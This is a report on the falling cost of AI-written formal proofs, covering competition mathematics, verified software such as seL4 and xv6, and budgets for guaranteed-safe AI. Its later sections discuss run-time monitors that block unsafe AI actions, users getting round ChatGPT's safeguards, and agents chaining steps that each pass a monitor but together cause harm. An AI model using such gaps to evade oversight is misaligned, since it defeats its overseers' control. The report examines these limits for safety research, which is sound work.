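The cost gap in the olympiad row understates the difference in token use between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.5 times as much per token as Gemini 3.1 Pro for input, cached input and output, at least on calls too short to trigger Gemini's long-input surcharge. It still cost less than a sixth as much per problem, so it must have used only about a seventeenth as many tokens, weighted by price. The two Opus models have identical prices, so the saving between them also comes from lower token use.

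OpenAI says that it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. If that holds for proofs, each proof could cost less even at a higher price per token. Two earlier OpenAI models fit this pattern. On the twelve 2025 Putnam problems, h1 spent an average of $47 per problem with GPT-5.2 and $6.84 with GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 tokens cost two to three times as much. The two runs used different formal versions of the problems, so the comparison is approximate.

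A newer model doesn't always lower the cost per proof. Humanfia's average cost on PutnamBench barely changed when its developers switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same token prices. The newer model completed the benchmark, but partly because some problem statements had been corrected.

Keeping the model and changing the harness gives the following results.

| Problems | Model | Other harness | h1 |
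|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 olympiad, all six | GPT-5.6 Sol | Humanfia, $21.23 | $8.07 |
| Formal Conjectures, 66 proved | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus, up to $100 | $25 cap |
| PutnamBench, 670 solved | GPT-5.5 | Humanfia, $44.60 | $9.17 |
| FormalQualBench, eight solved | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenGauss, $24.93 | $23.40 |

OpenGauss gives Claude Code written instructions to plan, prove, review and replan. The FormalQualBench row shows no real difference, because its costs cover only successful attempts and h1's result is the best of four runs. In the other three rows, the harness changes the cost by a factor of 2.6 to 5. A controller that decides when to give up, like the one Rögnvaldsson and colleagues built, can save more.

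On the Formal Conjectures set, changing the harness from Nexus to h1 lowered the cap by a factor of four, and changing the model from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered it by a further factor of almost three. The harness accounts for more of this elevenfold fall, but the Nexus figure is only an upper limit and may be too high. On the 2026 olympiad, the model mattered more than the harness.

These splits don't measure progress over a fixed period. Researchers could have built a loop like h1 sooner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different companies. A proper breakdown would require running old and new models in old and new harnesses on the same problems, then applying old and new prices to the recorded tokens. Nobody has published one that reaches back to 2024.

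### Familiar problems and unreliable prices

A model may also need fewer tokens because it saw a solution during training. Most Putnam problems have had published solutions for years, and some developers post their Lean proofs online, as Liu and colleagues did with all twelve of theirs in January 2026. A later model trained on those files could reproduce a proof instead of finding one, which would lower its cost on the benchmark but not on new problems.

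*Formal Conjectures* describes this risk for its own set of 100 settled statements. Of these, 34 are test lemmas, and about 98% of the test lemmas in the full collection already have a public Lean proof. The evaluators hid those proofs during the tests, but couldn't undo what a model had already learned from them. They have since released a second set of only research results that had no formal proof at the time. Costs on that set would be better evidence, at least until proofs of its statements appear online.

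Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect of earlier exposure to the problems or solutions, because most leading models are closed. Where possible, they used models released before the problems or their solutions: GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 for the 2025 Putnam competition, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the 2026 olympiad. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain the cost of $8 per olympiad problem. The fall in cost from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 on the 2025 Putnam problems is less certain, because both models came out after the competition and may have been trained on different amounts of published material.

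Price changes are a separate source of error. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the dollar cost of every proof made with it fell, but the amount of computation stayed the same. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found a cheaper way to run the model or accepted a lower profit. If a company later raises prices that didn't cover its costs, part of the decline in cost per proof will reverse. Measuring tokens per proof would avoid this problem, but a large model uses far more computation per token than a small one.

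### Total spending on the hardest problems

The cost of a typical benchmark proof has fallen, but the largest sums spent on a single proof have grown. The clearest example with a published cost is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

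OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved the problem. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

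Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. About 88 hours after the first agents started, it had proved that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity under a smooth external force. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

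OpenAI hasn't published an exact cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put it in the "millions of dollars". The token counts allow a rough estimate:

| Work counted | Output tokens | Cost at GPT-6 Astra's $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| All the problems attempted | 300 billion | $15 million |

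The $15 million estimate comes from a blog post by Willison (2026), who notes that the internal model may have a different cost structure. Neither figure includes input tokens, which could have been expensive because the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages that other agents had to read. However, OpenAI pays its own computing costs rather than its public prices.

The cost per proof again depends on how it is measured. The announcement covers two solved problems, Euler and Navier–Stokes, and the 300 billion tokens include those spent on unsuccessful work on other problems. Dividing the $15 million equally between the two results gives an all-in cost of $7.5 million each, although the Euler proof probably used only a small part of the tokens.

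The main h1 run on PutnamBench cost about $6,160 and produced 670 proofs. The output tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would have cost about a thousand times as much at public prices. OpenAI says it started the project because of rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and because its new model's results were unusually strong, so lower costs for routine proofs didn't directly cause this spending. But stronger models do bring harder problems within reach, and a company may then spend more in total even as each easy proof gets cheaper. Levent Alpöge and Claude's six-week project on the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later, though its cost isn't public.

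Aleph spent $0.09 on the easiest PutnamBench problem and $1,468.74 on the hardest, according to Logical Intelligence. Once Aleph had solved most of the benchmark, its developers raised the spending cap from $100 to $300 and then to $1,000. They spent more on the last 172 problems than on the first 500.

### What would slow the decline

Some savings can be made only once, such as switching from rewriting the whole proof after every error to making small edits, or starting to use the cache. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 already took 94% of its input from the cache on the Formal Conjectures set and 96% on FATE-X, so better caching can't lower the cost of that input much further. The next savings will have to come from fewer turns, shorter reasoning or better decisions about when to stop.

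Replacing an expensive model with a cheap one can also save only so much. Once DeepSeek V4 Flash can prove a theorem for a few cents, further savings require lower prices for the cheapest tokens or an even smaller model that can find the same proof. Token prices depend on chips, electricity and competition between providers, which progress in theorem proving doesn't necessarily affect. A shortage of computing power could raise prices.

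Costs that don't fall with search become more important over time. Suppose that finding a proof costs $10, and that checking it and reviewing the statement cost $2. If the search cost halves every three months and the other costs stay the same, the total changes as follows:

| Time | Search | Checking and review | Total | Halving time over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | $2.00 | $12.00 | |
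| After one year | $0.63 | $2.00 | $2.63 | 5.5 months |
| After two years | $0.04 | $2.00 | $2.04 | 33 months |

The total cost almost stops falling in the second year, even though search improves as fast as before. A specialist's half-hour review costs far more than $2, so the slowdown would come sooner for any proof whose statement someone has to review individually.

A change in the problems can have the same effect. If people use cheaper search to attempt harder theorems, the average cost per proof may stay level or rise, as Aleph's average did. The cost of proving any one theorem could still be falling, but people would see this only if they proved the old theorems again.

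## What it costs to prove programs correct

Proving a program correct involves many statements, most of them routine, whereas a prover working on a conjecture has a single statement, and often nobody knows whether it is true. Engineers write a specification, and a verification tool compares it with the code and generates a list of statements to prove, called proof obligations. These may include that an index never runs past the end of an array, that a sum never overflows, and that a function returns what its specification requires. An SMT solver, a program that settles many logical and arithmetic statements automatically, can prove most of them without a language model.

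Loops are harder to verify because they may run any number of times, so the solver can't check each pass separately. The prover has to come up with a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the loop starts and still holds after each pass.

### A small example

The program below adds up the first n odd numbers. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and is modelled on an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

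```
method SumOdds(n: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == n * n
{
  var k: nat := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant total == k * k
  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which promises that the result is n². The two `invariant` lines are the only help the solver needs. Dafny turns them into three main obligations:

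1. Before the first pass, both invariants hold. Here k and total are 0, so k ≤ n and total = k².
2. Each pass preserves them. If total is k² and k is less than n, the new total is k² + 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)², and k + 1 is at most n.
3. After the last pass, they imply the specification. The loop has stopped, so k is at least n. The first invariant says that k is at most n, so k = n and total = n².

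Dafny also has to show that the loop ends. If the programmer leaves out `k <= n`, the third obligation fails, because the solver can't rule out that k has passed n. A prover uses most of its tokens to find facts like this and the lemmas that support them.

### The VeriContest study

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete cost figures for program proofs. The team works at Asymptotic, a company that develops a verifier for the programming language Rust. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 competitive-programming problems, each with a Rust solution and an expert-reviewed specification. When the benchmark's creators gave models one attempt at each proof, without feedback, the best model succeeded on about 14%.

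Asymptotic's tool translates the programs and their specifications into Lean, which produces 1,325 theorems. A fixed sequence of tactics runs on each theorem first, and an agent then works on any goal that remains. In the main run, the agent had three hours and up to 40 official checks per theorem, and could run Lean any number of times between checks.

One of the programs reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time to a second number. Starting from 123 and 0, it reaches 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant that neither number is negative and that continuing from any of these pairs gives the same final answer. It wrote the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in two minutes.

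Serbanuta and colleagues proved every theorem in the benchmark twice. In the first run, Opus 5.5 wrote all the proofs. In the second, the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus proved only those that Luna failed to prove.

| | Opus 5.5 alone | Luna first, then Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved | 1,325 | 1,325 (1,146 by Luna, 179 by Opus) |
| Recorded cost | $1,792 | $643 |
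| Average cost per proof | $1.35 | $0.48 |
| Median time per proof | 3.4 minutes | 32 minutes |

Both runs proved every theorem, so these averages include the cost of failed attempts. The $643 is slightly too low, because 348 of Luna's 2,198 sessions have no usage record. If Luna accounted for the whole $643 and the missing sessions cost as much on average as the others, the total would be about $764, still less than half the cost of using Opus alone. The 32 minutes include abandoned attempts and time spent recovering from technical problems, so a better-run system might be faster.

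Trying a cheap model first saves money when a < pb, where a is the cheap model's average cost per theorem tried, p is the share it proves and b is the stronger model's average cost per theorem. Luna proved 86% of the theorems and Opus cost $1.35 per theorem, so Luna could have cost up to about $1.17 per theorem before the saving disappeared. The true limit is lower, because the theorems left for Opus are harder than average. For the theorems Luna failed to prove, trying it first added only about 9% to the cost of using Opus alone.

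A single mid-priced model might do even better. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems in a sample for about $0.40 each, though ten are too few to predict the cost of the whole benchmark. A cheap model can become expensive on hard theorems. Claude Haiku 5.5 tried the ten theorems that had cost most in the two-model run. At low reasoning effort, it stopped without proving any, for $0.15 in total, but at maximum effort it proved them all for $34.64, slightly more than the $33.09 they had cost with Luna and Opus.

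Costs vary much less than in competition mathematics. The most expensive proof in the Opus run cost $5.67, whereas Aleph Prover spent $1,468.74 on one Putnam problem. These programs are short, and an online judge had already accepted each solution, so they were probably correct before the prover started. The $1,792 excludes the experts' work on the specifications and the agents' work translating 239 of them.

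The cost was also low outside Lean. The researchers ran Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs in Verus, a verifier that adds specifications to Rust. With up to ten attempts per problem and feedback after each, it proved 49, at an average of $1.12 per proof. However, the reference proofs were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

### Dafny and Verus

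Dafny and Verus both pass proof obligations to an SMT solver, so a model usually writes hints for the solver instead of a complete proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that general models, given only a specification, wrote a verified program for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the gap doesn't measure the solver's contribution alone. The project spent about $25,000 on model calls. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, supplied the missing annotations for 86% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench.

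Proving code from real systems correct costs more. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 functions and lemmas from eight Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software, that people had already verified with Verus. The benchmark omits the proofs but keeps the statements of the helper lemmas the original developers used. A harder version, covering 460 of the tasks, omits those lemmas too. The table gives the results for three models.

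| Model | Helper lemmas | Proved | Average per task | All-in cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, specialised harness | given | 56% | $0.52 | $0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding agent | given | 81% | $5.60 | $7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding agent | given | 94% | $13.65 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding agent | removed | 57% | $10.80 | $19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding agent | removed | 87% | $52 | $60 |
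| The same, hardest project only | removed | 41% | $96 | $234 |

With Opus 4.5, removing the lemmas quadrupled the cost per proof. Part of the increase comes from the choice of tasks, because the harder version leaves out functions that never needed a lemma. The hardest project controls clusters of computers, and its proofs depend on long chains of lemmas. One task from that project cost more than $500, and Opus stopped without finishing the proof.

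In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed the lemmas gradually. One short function, which checks that a list is sorted and contains no value more than twice, originally needed 17 lemmas. The researchers made 24 versions of the task, from one with a single missing proof to one with no lemmas at all. As they removed more, success fell and cost rose. With a cap of $5 per attempt, the strongest agent solved the hardest version for 52 of 60 functions and other targets. It reliably solved only 35% of all versions, because the few targets it failed on had long chains of lemmas and therefore many versions.

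AI has also produced proofs that no person had written before. According to Yang and colleagues, models finished 33 proofs that the developers of one operating system had left incomplete. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that verified 23 more functions in a functioning memory manager, using 1,387 lines of proof. The developers of KVerus still recommend human review so that maintainers can work with the result.

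### The human baseline: seL4

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) Its developers finished proving that the C code meets its specification in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. The research group Trustworthy Systems gives the size of the original kernel as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and ran to about 200,000 lines, or 27 for each line of verified code.

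Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the labour.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications for seL4 | 0.5 |
| Correctness proof for seL4 | 11 |
| Later proofs of security properties | 4.1 |

The first four items add up to 22.7 person-years, which the team valued at $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a second kernel built with the same methods would take 8 person-years, or $127 per line. Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the correctness proof. These invariants included facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve, so they were much harder to find than the invariants of a single loop.

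AI systems can now write some of seL4's proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters that proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. General models can misapply the project's own conventions. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models correctly identified a theorem as coming from seL4 but misused `wp`, a tactic specific to this kind of proof. In all these tests, people had already written the theorem statements and most of the supporting lemmas, so the results don't show what it would cost to verify seL4 from the beginning with AI.

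### A whole kernel proved with AI

A better comparison is xv6, a teaching version of Unix with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it in 102 days with Claude Code and the proof assistant Rocq (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Their proof covers the compiled machine code running on several processor cores at once, with interrupts and power failures, whereas the original seL4 proof covered C code on a single core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved what several user programs print on the screen.

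The finished project has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which agents wrote about 1.27 million and tools generated the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions and also rented several servers.

The same tokens would cost far more at list prices than they did by subscription. The surviving logs record 235.3 million output tokens, about 2.5 billion uncached input tokens and 171.8 billion cached ones. At Claude Fable 5.2's rates, these would cost about $9,400, $20,000 and $34,400 respectively, or $64,000 in total. More than half of that total is for rereading text the agents had already seen. The true figure could be lower, because the agents did much of the work with other Claude models, or higher, because about 9% of the sessions are missing from the logs.

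A comparison with seL4 should include labour. If both researchers worked full-time for the 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years. At the roughly $140,000 per person-year implied by seL4's figures, their labour would cost about $78,000. Adding the tokens at list price brings xv6 to about $21 per line, a seventeenth of seL4's $362 and a sixth of the estimate for a second kernel. Pricing the labour at today's higher wages would narrow the gap. seL4's figure also includes designing the kernel, whereas xv6 already existed.

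The researchers supplied the overall design and most of the important abstractions. For the file system, agents first wrote specifications about individual bytes on the disk, which made the proofs too complicated to finish. The researchers had the agents describe files and directories instead. Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, so the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. In three cases they needed three tries.

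The team was even smaller in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026), where one person with consumer subscriptions spent five weeks directing agents that built and verified a chain from application code to a processor design. Nobody reviewed the proofs by hand, but Hickey kept control of the statements and designs.

### Multiplying the cost of one function

A buyer might estimate the cost of verifying a system by multiplying the cost per function by the number of functions. The xv6 project allows a rough test of this method because it has 209 linking files, one for each kernel function. The next table multiplies 209 by the cost per proof from each of the two benchmarks.

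| Price used | Per proof | For 209 functions |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, Opus 5.5 | $1.35 | $280 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, Opus 4.5, lemmas given | $15 | $3,000 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, Opus 4.5, lemmas removed | $60 | $12,500 |
| The same, hardest project only | $234 | $49,000 |
| xv6, all tokens at Fable 5.2's prices | | $64,000 |

The VeriContest price gives an estimate more than 200 times too low. Even the price from the hardest Verus project gives an estimate that is too low, although Opus 4.5 was an older model and should have needed more tokens.

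One reason is that much of the work of verifying a system doesn't belong to any single function. Proofs of the kernel functions make up only 35% of the lines that agents wrote for xv6. The rest includes reasoning about the processor, invariants shared by many functions, specifications and the user programs. If tokens were spent in proportion to lines, the proofs of the 209 functions would account for about $22,500, or $107 each. Even someone who knew that $107 was the correct cost per function would miss nearly two-thirds of the total by multiplying it by the number of functions. The proportion will differ in other projects, since few people verify programs at such a low level.

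Multiplication gives a total for VeriContest because its programs are independent. In a system, however, one function's proof relies on the specifications of other functions. If a low-level function's specification is too weak, the proofs of the functions that call it may fail, and somebody has to go back and strengthen the specification.

The chance of proving a whole project correct can't be calculated by simply multiplying the chances for its specifications either, because failures cluster in certain projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications, or about 63 per project. An agent with an independent 94% chance of proving each specification would complete a project of that size only 2% of the time. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects (63%) but proved nothing in the hardest ones. On those projects,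 agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of lemmas that many proofs could share.

Agents in this test also wrote the code. Sometimes that made the proof easier, because they could choose a simpler algorithm that met the same specification. In harder projects, their changes to one part of the code broke proofs in another.

### Changing the code

Each change to a program can invalidate old proofs. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to reverify a function every time they edit it. Klein and colleagues describe how much work different changes to seL4 took when people wrote the proofs.

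| Change | Work to build it | Work to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call, independent of other features | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Temporary permissions for replying to messages | not given | about 1 person-year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much work as the original proof. It broke assumptions about permissions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The proof work a change requires can therefore depend more on how many invariants it affects than on how much code it changes.

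AI has made routine repairs much cheaper. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof to a new version of xv6 26 times. Each recompilation moved instructions and addresses, so even a small edit could break proofs throughout the project. In the 25 updates with surviving records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Together, the 25 repairs took 1.8% of the project's agent time, worth about $1,150 at list prices, or $46 per update. Rechecking everything took 81 minutes on 24 processor cores and would add about $1.60 at 5 cents per core-hour.

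Changing what the code should do was slower. The longest update took 12.2 hours, because the new code contained an extra check and its specification had to change as well. While proving what the user programs print, the researchers repeatedly found that their system-call specifications were too weak. Each correction took about an hour and often revealed another problem. They saved time by having several agents review a proposed design before anyone tried to prove it.

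### Wrong specifications

A proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. In the Dafny example, if the specification said `total >= 0` instead of `total == n * n`, the program would still verify, but the proof would show only that the sum isn't negative. Models aren't yet reliable at writing specifications. In the original *VeriContest* (2026) tests, the best model turned a problem description into an acceptable specification 57% of the time, while the best score for writing the code was 98%.

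Failed proofs can reveal mistakes in a specification. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to its abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one, roughly half to fix bugs. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that the reference code is wrong. This option exposed several errors human reviewers had missed, and it keeps a prover from using its whole budget on an impossible task.

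A specification that is too weak is harder to notice because its proof succeeds. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the work was finished. The agent replied that the theorem about recovering files after a crash was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but nobody had read that far.

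As with the Fermat proof, people need to review only the final theorem. In xv6, however, the theorem's statement about what the user sees depends on the standard model of the processor and on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, about two-thirds as many lines as the kernel has.

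## The share of a guaranteed-safe AI budget that proof search would take

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of a guaranteed-safe AI budget proof search would take. The formula for the share is simple:

share = (number of proof obligations × all-in cost per proof) / total budget

The hard part of estimating this share is getting the inputs. The next table shows how many proofs $10 million would buy at three prices if all of it were spent on proof search.

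| Price per proof | Where the price comes from | Proofs for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.48 | Short Rust programs, with a cheap model trying first | 21 million |
| $300 | Assumed, in line with the few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem in AlphaProof Nexus | 33,000 |
| $26,000 | AlphaProof's largest budget for one olympiad problem | 385 |

The $300 and $26,000 prices exclude failed searches, so the actual numbers of proofs would be lower. These figures and the scenarios that follow are illustrative calculations, not forecasts by any funder or developer.

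### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss the inputs that lead to harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Above some level of risk, the researchers want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee. It would have three parts:

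- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The evidence can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

One suggested near-term project is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model could describe how the machine turns commands into DNA. The verifier would have to prove that no command produces a sequence on the list.

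The researchers rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator that is itself a trained black box | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | A complete formal account of everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof that the chance of failure is below a stated limit |

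Dalrymple and colleagues accept automated testing instead of a proof as the basis for a guarantee, if the developer can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have not yet covered. A developer who relied on such tests would spend little or nothing on proof search.

When the guarantee is a proof, the world model affects how much there is to prove. People are too complex to predict exactly, so the researchers suggest that the model should include a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier then has to prove that the system is safe under all of them.

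### What ARIA has budgeted

The most detailed public budget is for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2024) put the programme's funding at £59 million over four years. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, a specialised AI system that would use them, and tests in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

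The first two amounts in the table come from *Safeguarded AI* and *ARIA*, funding notices by Innovate UK Business Connect. The others come from ARIA's own documents.

| Part of the programme | Amount announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | Went ahead |
| Software infrastructure and user interfaces | £14.2 million | Went ahead |
| Machine learning | £18 million | Cancelled in 2025, with the money moved to the tools |
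| Cybersecurity | £20 million, later £22 million | Eight projects funded |

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part because general models were improving quickly. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected many of the necessary skills to appear soon without a dedicated team. In effect, ARIA chose to use companies' models instead of paying to train its own.

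Nora Ammann, another of the proposal's 17 authors, has since become programme director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason for the change of direction. The original plan was intended to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on protecting society from attacks on critical software.

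According to the current page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, the eight cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. They share £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each.

The call for cybersecurity proposals comes close to giving a budget for proof search, though none of these sums is one. ARIA expects most of the money to go on computing and a team of two to four people, and estimates that teams will budget up to £200,000 for computing per eight-week sprint (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). In each sprint, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and both results shape the next target.

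A project of 10 to 15 months could fit five to eight sprints, so its computing could cost up to £1.0–1.6 million, or 36–58% of the average award. Proof search would take a smaller share, because that money also has to cover AI work on code, specifications and tests.

A budget share for proof search means little unless the reader knows which token price was used. In the finished xv6 operating-system project, the tokens cost $64,000 at list prices, or 45% of the combined cost of tokens and labour. The share falls below 4% based on what the researchers actually paid for their Claude subscriptions.

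### Proving the software around an AI

A developer could try to prove properties of the software around an AI system, of each action the system proposes, or of the neural network itself. The software is the most familiar case. ARIA's call suggests proving that the software that runs AI models keeps their weights secret, or that one customer's data can't leak to another. Other targets include the programs that control access to a network.

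The number of proof obligations is fixed for any one version of the software, however many questions the AI answers. The $64,000 of tokens for xv6 comes to about $9.60 for each of its 6,657 lines. If the cost grew in proportion to size, verifying 100,000 lines would cost $960,000, or 9.6% of a $10 million budget, and verifying a million lines would take 96%.

This estimate assumes that proof cost grows in proportion to system size. It could be too low, because larger systems have more shared invariants, or too high, because xv6's proof went down to machine code, which made it unusually expensive for its size. Later changes add less. An average xv6 update cost $46, so a thousand updates at that price would cost $46,000.

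Time may limit such projects more than the computing budget does. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, ARIA's £200,000 per sprint is $260,000, enough to buy the tokens for four projects like xv6. But xv6 took two people 102 days, and a sprint has only six weeks for building and verifying.

These proofs also leave much of the AI's behaviour uncovered. A verified network boundary can stop an AI agent from reaching a forbidden server but not from giving a user dangerous advice. Whether advice is dangerous depends on what the user does next, so proving it safe requires a world model.

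### Proving each action safe

A stricter design would require a new proof before every action. An AI system that acts once a second would then need about 31.5 million proofs a year, and the total compute would depend on how hard each proof is.

| Cost per proof | Cost for one year | Share of a $10 million budget | How long $10 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $315,000 | 3% | 32 years |
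| $0.48 | $15 million | 150% | 8 months |
| $200 | $6.3 billion | 63,000% | 14 hours |

The one-cent price is roughly what the cheapest systems spend to prove a high-school competition problem. The $200 price is a little below the $234 per proof that Claude Opus 4.5 needed on the hardest project in VeruSAGE-Bench. Nobody has measured the price of a proof that a real action is safe, so any of the three prices could be wrong. Checking the proofs would cost far less than finding them, adding about $5,000 a year at 0.016 cents per proof, the upper estimate for short competition proofs.

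Proof search also takes time. When Opus 5.5 verified short Rust programs, the median proof took 3.4 minutes. If that were also the average, a system that acted once a second and needed a proof for each action would have about 200 proofs in progress at any time, and its actions would be delayed by an average of 3.4 minutes. That delay might be acceptable for reordering medicines, but not for braking a self-driving car.

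Developers can avoid most of this cost by verifying a monitor, a program that blocks any action that breaks fixed rules. Once they have proved the monitor correct, checking each action is an ordinary calculation with no proof search. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest run-time monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't. If such a monitor had 1,000 proof obligations at $234 each, the proofs would cost $234,000, or about 2% of the $10 million. Proving every action separately at $0.48 would cost 65 times as much in the first year alone.

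Reusing proofs also lowers the cost. If only one action in a thousand differs from everything the system has already proved safe, it needs about 31,500 new proofs a year instead of 31.5 million. At $200 each, they would cost $6.3 million.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, reports that run-time monitoring is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps, so an agent could take a series of steps that each pass the check but together cause harm. Blocking unsafe actions can also leave the agent unable to do its job. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, intercepting most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. The survey calls this loss of usefulness the "verifier tax". It is not included in the cost of producing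 a proof.

### Proving things about the neural network

Proving that the network itself behaves safely would be more ambitious, because the guarantee would cover whatever the network does. The prices of ordinary provers can't be used to estimate what this kind of proof would cost.

Most research on network verification addresses a narrower problem. In a typical case, a network has correctly classified a picture of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size would alter the answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between tools that do this. Each tool ran on a rented computer and had at most six hours for a set of related problems, such as 100 pictures at 3.6 minutes each. Proofs for those 100 pictures would not cover any others,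 so the number of proofs needed grows with the number of inputs to be covered.

Each of these problems can also be hard. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing which case applies to every unit reduces the network to linear equations, which are easy to analyse. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a solver, Reluplex, that splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Reluplex verified properties of networks with 300 units, which have about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations.

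*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a 300-unit network. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that some methods that always reach an answer could by then handle several thousand units, though their worst-case time still grew exponentially.

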